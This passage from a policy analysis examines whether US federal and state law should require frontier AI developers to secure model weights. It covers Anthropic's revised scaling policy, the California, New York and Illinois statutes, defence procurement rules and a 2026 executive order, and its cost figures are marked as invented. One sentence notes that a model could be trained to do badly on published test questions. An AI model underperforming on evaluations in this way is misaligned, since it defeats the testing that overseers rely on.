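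Janet Egan of CNAS came closer to asking for a mandate. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the Action Plan, she argued that companies lacked the intelligence about foreign attackers that they needed to respond proportionately. She thought collaboration with the government would help fill that gap, and wanted it to include data centre operators as well as developers. But she added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed".

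She made a fuller case that November with two colleagues. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argued that a company's commercial incentives do not match the country's security interests. A developer whose weights are stolen may lose customers to a cheaper copy, but it does not bear the damage to others if the thief uses the model to attack a power grid, or the country's loss of military advantage. Economists call such costs externalities, and a company that ignores them will buy less security than the country needs.

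This argument applies even to a careful developer. Its managers may know exactly how an intruder could get from an office laptop to the server that holds the weights, yet leave the connection in place because cutting it would slow their engineers and other people would bear most of the harm from a theft. Better intelligence about attackers would help them estimate the developer's own risk, but it would not give them a reason to pay to reduce the risk to others.

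Egan and colleagues also doubted that voluntary promises would last. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks for managing the risks of their models, but none was binding, and following them was becoming more expensive as the models improved. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on what its systems could do and how outsiders had helped to assess the risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief description of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Critics of the delay included sixty British parliamentarians. The delay shows how a company can fall behind on a promise during a competitive launch, although it did not involve weight storage.

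The paper's recommendations were milder than this diagnosis might suggest. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, and officials to prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation failed. Those measures would give the government more information about dangerous models but would not require a developer to isolate its server.

### A worked example

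The following figures are invented. They show how a reasonable company and a reasonable government could reach different conclusions about the same security measures.

A developer is considering isolated storage, stricter staff checks and limits on outgoing data. Together they would cost $0.6 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and the country $20 billion, including the developer's loss. The measures might also delay research by making engineers wait for access, at a further cost of $1.5 billion a year.

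The expected saving is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss. For the developer this is 0.08 × $5 billion, or $0.4 billion a year.

| What the calculation includes | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own loss of $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion worse off |
| The country's loss of $20 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion better off |
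| The country's loss and the delay to research | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.5 billion worse off |

The developer would reject the measures, even though the country would gain from them if they did not delay research. A mandate could correct this, and so could a subsidy of slightly more than $0.2 billion a year, which would make the measures worthwhile for the developer. The bargain the Institute for Progress proposed in 2025 would have worked in much the same way.

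Without the delay, the measures are worth buying if a theft would cost the country more than $7.5 billion, but the delay raises that threshold to $26.25 billion. At a loss of $20 billion, even perfect security would be a bad purchase with the delay, because eliminating the 10% risk would save $2 billion a year and cost $2.1 billion.

There is little evidence for most of these quantities:

- **The chance of theft.** RAND's ratings of attackers do not give a yearly probability for a particular company, or the reduction that a set of measures would bring.
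- **The cost of protection.** Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to need roughly 5–10% of its employees, and later described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. It did not publish a total.
- **The developer's loss.** Training costs indicate what a thief might save, but they do not measure the developer's lost sales.
- **The country's loss.** The Cipher Brief published an FBI estimate that Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. This covers every industry, so it cannot be used as the price of one stolen model. It also leaves out harm to people who do not own the stolen property.
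- **The cost of delay.** This may be the hardest to estimate, since the value of research that finishes late depends on what competitors achieve in the meantime. None of the works in this dispute that argue about innovation and security puts a figure on it for weight protection.

Anyone who claims that a mandate would clearly pay for itself, or clearly would not, is therefore relying on judgement about several unknown quantities.

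The example also leaves out the other developers. If five companies hold equally useful models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If one company cuts its risk to 2%, that figure falls only to about 36%, but if all five do, it falls below 10%. The benefit of one company acting alone could be even smaller, because thieves would probably turn to its less secure competitors. This strengthens the case for a common standard, provided the standard is worth its cost.

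### How Anthropic rewrote its promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether voluntary promises last. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), published by the research organisation GovAI. The policy committed Anthropic to guarding its weights better as its models gained more dangerous capabilities.

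Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included unusually strong promises for a voluntary document. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company would first look for an equally safe temporary measure, such as an isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities until ASL-3 security was in place.

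The policy required stronger security for some future models. Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from theft by states, before it trained or deployed a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. It expected to need the same standard for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic had not yet defined what ASL-4 would involve.

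Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the protections already in place and dropped the unilateral promise to reach the higher standard.

| Matter | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing protection of weights | ASL-3, aimed at most attackers other than states that target the company | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
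| Theft by states | ASL-4 security required for a model that dramatically accelerates AI development | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic's own plan for that stage | Meet the standard before training or deploying the model | Carry out ambitious security research and monitor internal development closely |
| Failure to reach the required protection | Temporary measures, or else deletion of weights and a pause in training | No general promise to pause; delays promised in certain competitive situations |
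| Form of the future requirement | A security standard that Anthropic still had to define | A "strong argument" that theft will not significantly increase catastrophic risk |

The delays in version 3.0 depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but it can end the delay if it loses that lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will delay its own work until it matches their level of protection. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

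Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection that it could reduce if competitors did not follow. Now it promises a lower level, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

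Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. It had introduced ASL-3 on its own, but said higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's doubts about whether developers could reach SL5. It also said that tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

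This is more honest than leaving in place a promise the company did not expect to fulfil. But RAND's remark about SL5 is poor evidence that SL4 is also unachievable, and version 3.0 treats SL4 as roughly the right industry standard for the more dangerous models. The collective-action argument is stronger, because a developer that bought SL4 security alone would bear the full cost while thieves could still target its competitors.

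**The May 2025 change.** Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard before this revision. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. It excluded from the standard all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had regular access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

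ASL-3 therefore did not cover theft by an engineer whose job included access to the weights, even if he acted alone. RAND's SL3 requires developers to withstand that threat, so ASL-3 was weaker on this point than its name might suggest. Anthropic still promised controls against other employees, such as someone in sales trying to reach the server from an office laptop.

Anthropic argued that the main danger from these models was many people using them without safeguards to make weapons. It said a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of its few employees with access. This argument is persuasive if the thief is a spy who keeps the copy secret, but less so if the thief publishes the weights, because one leak could give everyone the model. Version 3.0 acknowledges the wider problem, recommending that developers of the most capable systems protect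 against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left on model releases. He objected that the company would both make the argument for safety and judge whether it was good enough. His criticism is too sweeping if applied to weight storage, since Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections, but it is fair about the standard for resisting state attackers.

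Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but later viewed it more favourably because Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections and would publish more about its risks. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public list of non-binding goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company met one of these goals on 2 April 2026 by starting two ambitious research projects on information security. Starting this research is useful but falls far short of meeting SL4.

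The critics were therefore right that a developer can withdraw an expensive promise before having to keep it. Anthropic did this openly and legally, and its board could approve the change without asking the government. In 2025 the government abandoned the reporting duty and the export rule just as easily, so a mandate would be more durable than a company policy mainly if Congress wrote it into a statute.

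Williams and Freund also found a tension in Anthropic's position. They argued that if only collective action can make strong security affordable, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds its competitors. The company partly agrees. Version 3.0 describes outside governance of all relevant frontier developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later proposal for legislation, includes a section on protecting weights and training infrastructure.

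### The case against a fixed standard

The administration's arguments were mostly about AI regulation in general. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology, a passage the Action Plan quotes. In September Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that broad overregulation "incentivizes centralization, stifles innovation". Neither statement addresses theft. Rules about the political content of a chatbot's answers and rules about locking a server room may both be regulation, but they impose very different burdens.

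The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, dealt more directly with security in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which praised the plan for treating cybersecurity as essential to progress rather than "a mere compliance exercise". The paper recommended flexible measures based on risk, since the threats cross industries and borders. This fits a voluntary approach well, but a regulator could also write a flexible rule, and R Street did not explicitly argue against security mandates.

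**Fixed standards become outdated.** Anthropic's decision to abandon lists of required controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid", supports this argument. A security rule written for one large data centre may fit badly when a developer trains a model across several. An attacker may also find a way around the listed controls, while the company keeps spending money on them because the law requires it.

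The usual answer is to specify a result, such as withstanding an attack by a criminal gang, and let companies choose the methods. Anthropic adopted this approach for ASL-3 in October 2024. But a result is harder to check than a list of controls. An official can check whether a server is connected to the office network, but two experts may disagree about whether it would withstand such an attack. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A regulator would probably need both a broad duty and a short list of basic controls that it could update.

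**Compliance slows research and favours large firms.** Security measures can slow research even at a company that supports them, because researchers need quick access to models and may have to wait for approval. Large companies can also absorb fixed costs more easily. In another invented example, a compliance programme that costs $50 million a year takes up 1% of a $5 billion budget but 10% of a $500 million budget. A new competitor might delay a promising model to avoid crossing the legal threshold.

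A narrow rule would reduce this problem. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, for example, would have affected only a few large companies. Anthropic suggested sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work. But exempting companies based on size alone would be risky, because a small company can also hold dangerous weights, and thieves would have good reason to target it.

**Developers already want to protect their weights.** This is clearly true to some extent. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 without any federal law requiring it, and reported that the cost was reasonable. Its weights are valuable, and a theft could embarrass it with customers and investors. The argument is strongest for protection against ordinary criminals, where a developer can expect the losses it avoids to cover the cost. It is weaker for protection against a state, because the cost is much higher and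 the public bears more of the loss from a theft.

**Companies share more with a partner than with a regulator.** A developer that asks officials to test its network shows them its weaknesses. If they can fine it for those weaknesses, its lawyers may advise it not to ask. CAISI's cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic supports this argument on product flaws, but it included no announced inspection of how the companies store weights. Egan and colleagues warned that companies would become less open as the consequences of disclosure grew worse.

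The Cipher Brief published a more detailed case for partnership a few months before the Action Plan. The author agreed with the critics that companies could not stop foreign intelligence services alone, but mostly proposed helping companies instead of compelling them. CISA, the NSA and the FBI would publish voluntary guidelines for protecting unreleased models, much as American health authorities publish advice on handling dangerous germs. Intelligence officers would give companies classified briefings. The government would also designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put one agency in charge of helping the sector.

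The piece also noted that some experts thought no one could use today's commercial products to defend an internet-connected system against a state. If they are right, a law requiring such protection immediately would put every developer in violation without preventing theft. Research and government help would have to come first. This is a good objection to requiring SL5 now, but not to requiring a lower standard that companies can already meet.

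Partnership and regulation can also coexist. The author's model for helping AI developers was an Energy Department programme that shares information about cyber risks with electricity companies. The programme operates even though those companies must also follow mandatory cybersecurity standards. Congress could similarly require AI developers to meet basic standards while protecting information they volunteer about new threats.

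### Evidence from other regulated industries

Electricity companies and defence contractors should provide the most relevant evidence, since both work under mandatory cyber rules and face foreign spies. The best measure would compare the change in successful intrusions after the rules took effect with the change at similar companies that did not have to follow them. People debating the security of AI weights have made little use of such figures. The figures would also be hard to interpret, because a new rule may require companies to look for and report breaches they previously missed, so the recorded number could rise even as security improved.

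The Defense Department relied for years on contractors' own assurances that they met its cyber requirements, and later introduced a certification scheme to check them. Its experience suggests that a requirement nobody checks may be little better than a voluntary promise. But checks cost money, and the department's experience does not show whether certification would prevent enough theft to justify that cost for an AI developer.

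Egan and colleagues compared two other cases, aviation and European technology law. In the early twentieth century, aviation leaders wanted federal rules because passengers did not trust aircraft. Several agencies and the armed forces shared responsibility for safety, and enforcement was weak, until what became the Federal Aviation Administration was created in 1958. Egan and colleagues credit the unified system with greatly reducing risks and reassuring the public, which helped the industry grow.

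They acknowledge that AI has more varied and speculative dangers than aircraft. Theft is another difference, because investigators can examine a crash and change the rules, whereas a developer may never discover that someone has copied its weights. Passengers also have an immediate interest in a safe aircraft, while customers can keep using a model without noticing that its weights have been stolen. Market pressure for better weight security is therefore likely to be weaker than for safe flights.

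The European case is about the costs of regulation. Egan and colleagues note that European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the EU's AI Act could reduce productivity gains from AI by 15%, or by 30% combined with other European rules. In a 2024 survey of people in European technology, more than half thought that the AI Act and the EU's data-protection law had made it harder to start and expand companies.

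These figures are a reasonable warning against complicated regulation, but they are weak evidence of what guarding weights would cost. Europe's share of models fell before companies had to comply with the AI Act, and Europe also had less investment and lost researchers to better-paid American jobs. The IMF's estimate covers a large body of law, most of which has nothing to do with theft. A narrow security rule for a few frontier developers could cost far less, or it could be expensive in ways the European figures do not measure.

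Egan and colleagues also warn that too little regulation could eventually harm innovation. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, American approvals for new reactors stopped for more than 30 years, although Three Mile Island caused no deaths. A major AI disaster, perhaps one caused by a stolen model, could provoke a similar reaction, so modest security rules adopted early could spare developers much harsher ones later. This benefit is real but uncertain, because the public would first have to learn that attackers had used stolen weights.

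## Binding duties from states, defence law and the European Union

In 2025 Congress passed no law on how AI developers in general must protect their weights, and legislated only on AI that the armed forces buy. California has a weaker requirement than a general rule of that kind. Since 1 January 2026, its SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for securing unreleased weights. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

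### What California's SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan appeared. It was the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to *California's SB 53* by the Future of Privacy Forum. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

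AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally refers to weights that the developer has not published, so the clause probably covers a chatbot already in public use as well as a model still in the laboratory. The clause does not mention training methods.

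The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It may redact passages to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other things, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. Allowing redactions is sensible, since a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief, but the public may learn little about how a developer stores its weights.

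Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a proper framework, misleading the public about its compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so one badly protected server might count as one violation or several.

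SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections, so the Attorney General would have to learn of a problem some other way. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, so a security engineer who knows that her employer ignores its published plan could tell the state. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

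### A plan that the developer writes itself

Suppose a developer's office laptops can reach the server holding its weights, and its published framework promises to limit access by job and review the list of authorised staff every year. If it does both, it complies with SB 53, even though an intruder could still copy the weights through a laptop. A second developer with an identical server would break the law if it promised to isolate the server and missed its own deadline, although its weights would be no easier to steal than the first developer's.

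Under a fixed standard, an official could check both servers against the same written requirement, and both would fail. SB 53 lets each company choose its own requirement, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the company's promises vague. The law asks developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices, but it does not require any particular security level, and NIST has not finished its guidance on model theft.

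SB 53 still does more than the federal reporting duty that ended in January 2025, because it requires developers to follow the practices they have described. A developer that put a commitment like Anthropic's old ASL-4 promise into its SB 53 framework could still withdraw the commitment, but would have to publish the change and justify it.

### Thefts that developers need not report

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying them out, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

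Suppose a developer finds in March that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights. The theft alone doesn't trigger either deadline, because nobody has been hurt. In June the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer must now report, if it discovers the connection, but other companies have gone three months without a warning about how the thieves got in. A state that quietly uses the stolen model for research might never cause a reportable incident.

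The injury condition probably spares developers from reporting every suspicious login, but it excludes the thefts that matter most to national security. A better rule could require reports of confirmed copying and leave out minor attempts. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, lists the removal of weights as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury.

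### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stricter law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to write a security protocol with "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". That standard would have given courts a basis for finding a company's plan too weak, which SB 53 doesn't provide. The earlier version also required annual outside audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

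The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still required developers to report a theft of weights that had caused no injury. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the theft only had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, the developer in the example would probably have had to report in March.

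Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), called the changes "certain clarifications", but they went much further on weight security. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) replaces the original article with one close to SB 53, including the injury condition. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

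New York kept some differences. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and, if they are privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. That could help reveal a foreign investor with a way to access the weights. The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could therefore ask for more information about weight storage, but the act does not clearly authorise it to set a storage standard.

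### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act repeats California's clause on weights almost word for word, but goes further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

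The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor see the unredacted framework and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies. The audit report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

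This comes closer to an inspection than anything in the other two state laws. An auditor who reads the access logs could discover that office laptops can reach the server, and would have to report it if the developer had promised isolation in its framework. If the developer had promised only to review the access list, the auditor could find that it complied. The auditor may recommend ways to improve compliance, but the act does not require an assessment of whether the plan would stop a capable thief. The act requires auditors to have access to expertise in frontier model safety but not in network security, so the quality of the audits will depend heavily on whom developers hire.

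| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a plan for unreleased weights | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Required level of protection | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Theft of weights reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury |
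| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the plan | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Developers cannot easily avoid these laws by moving. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major developer. It reports that only a handful of models now exceed the 10^26 threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test would exempt some of these models' developers from the duty to publish a plan.

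OpenAI supports the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. At least for weights, a developer could use nearly the same framework in all three states, which weakens the objection that state laws must produce conflicting rules. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence that the laws would keep weights secure, because they let the company decide how much protection to promise.

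### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

President Trump tried to discourage such laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Secretary to identify laws that the administration considered onerous. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

The order did not cancel any state statute, which a president generally cannot do alone. To free developers from SB 53, the administration would need a court to block the law or Congress to override it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Challengers might argue in court that California is regulating commerce between the states, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. New York may have a slightly better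 defence, because its act expressly covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

The order does not appear to have suspended any of the duties on weights by early October 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year. The threat of a lawsuit may have encouraged New York to move closer to California's version, but Hochul did not give that as a reason in her memo, and companies had their own reasons to want similar rules in both states.

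The administration also did not immediately offer a binding federal alternative. *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, previewed a policy framework for building cybersecurity into American AI technology. His preview created no duties for developers.

### Security terms for AI bought by the military

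A week after the order, Congress's annual defence authorisation act became law. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the physical and cyber security of AI that the department acquires, and then to write it into the department's contract rules. The AI it covers expressly includes model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop a system, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

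The framework must address theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, and prioritise the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, such as the networks that handle classified information. The department should build on NIST's publications and its own certification scheme for contractors. Unlike the state laws, these rules would require developers to meet requirements set by the government.

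Section 1513 is a procurement condition, so it binds only companies with contracts to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The definition covers the weights of an acquired system and all stages of the system's development, so the department could arguably require those companies to protect the original weights on their own servers as well as any copy in a military data centre. The department would have to decide how far to go, because the act also requires it to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does.

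Congress also required the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of stronger security. It did not prescribe a method or assign a value to delay, so two secretaries could write very different rules from the same evidence, particularly for expensive measures such as completely separate networks.

The act sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The secretary only had to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. As of early October 2026, the department does not appear to have published the framework or the matching contract rules. Contractors will have new duties only after it publishes both, although their existing cybersecurity obligations still apply. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* predicts that the requirements will have a significant effect because the department buys so much.

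Two other provisions assign work to the government. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on AI security, including protections against AI-specific threats, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The act also provides for NSA guidance on protecting advanced AI, but a developer without a relevant contract would not have to follow it.

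### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty on American developers that offer their models in the European Union. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if the company and its servers are in the United States. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, in which the developer sets a security goal naming the attackers its measures must withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still satisfy the act by other means. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both the code and SB 53 vary their reporting deadlines with the severity of an incident. The code, however, treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach,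 which a signatory should report within five days even if nobody is hurt. Fines under the act can also be far larger than under SB 53, at up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's power to fine model providers was due to begin in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how much security the Commission will consider adequate.

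## June 2026: a voluntary testing order and a binding export letter

In June 2026 the federal government acted twice within ten days on AI models that can break into computers. President Trump signed an order on 2 June inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models. The company switched both models off for everyone, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement 18 days later.

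### Mythos and the abandoned draft

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could rapidly find security flaws across computer networks. The company withheld it from the public for safety reasons and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through its Project Glasswing programme. Around the start of June, Anthropic announced that the programme would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including water and healthcare operators, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

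Until then the administration had mostly treated AI rules as a burden on industry. Mythos raised a security problem because it could help officials repair government networks or help an enemy break into them. On 5 May, the day CAISI announced its three new testing agreements, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become "a gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models. Government Executive reported that Mythos was a major reason for the government's discussions and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also added to the concern.

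Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the order.

Officials concentrated on testing new models and getting them to defenders early rather than on how Anthropic stored the weights, even though capabilities like these also make a theft of the weights more harmful.

A first draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned it in May, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* confirms. The exact day, 21 May, is less certain because it comes from American Courant, a small opinion site. *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), from Your AI Reference, another minor site, cites the Council on Foreign Relations in attributing the decision to concern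 that the draft would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

Some officials wanted to make testing mandatory. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, won the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing.

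### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses frontier models in Section 3. That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and design a framework around it.

The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director consults other officials before deciding which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge, when one might have expected a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies had to consult NIST when designing the test, but the order does not mention CAISI.

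A developer could train a model to do badly on published questions, so it makes sense to keep such a test secret. But secrecy also makes it hard for companies to plan around the threshold. Under Biden's reporting duty, a company could calculate before starting a training run whether it would exceed 10^26 operations, whereas under the new order it has to ask the government. The threshold also depends only on cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

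Under the framework, developers would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will also get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, and public release might not come until well after October. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days would still be within the order's terms. Just Security notes that the order does not state the purpose of the government's access, although press reports suggest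 that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities.

The trusted partners would use covered models to strengthen "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Anthropic was already doing this through Glasswing, but the government would now help choose the members. Early access would help a power company, for example, repair its software before attackers get a similar model. It would also create more ways for unauthorized people to reach the model, as the April breach of Mythos Preview showed.

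Under the order, the government's access to a developer's model is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". This is the only passage in Section 3 about keeping a model secure, and it applies to officials' use of the model. It partly addresses the concern that testing creates another copy for thieves to target, but it leaves the specific requirements to the framework. A developer could not rely on the order to sue if officials lost its model because, under its final section, the order creates no enforceable rights.

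Section 3 ends with the clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted, which provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause prevents officials from basing a licensing scheme on Section 3, but it does not stop them from using another law. The order's general provisions expressly preserve agencies' existing powers, one of which Commerce used ten days later.

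### Whether the order requires developers to secure their weights

The order does not require developers to secure their own weights, and it does not contain the word "weights". Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section requires developers to carry out that policy.

The order's binding instructions applied to government bodies. CISA had 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems, and the Defense Department had to prioritize defending its own. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but companies did not have to take part. If this work fixed flaws in software that AI developers also use, the developers' networks would become somewhat safer.

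The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a thief who used an AI agent to break into a developer's server. This priority would do little to deter foreign intelligence services, whose officers American courts can rarely reach, and it places no duty on developers.

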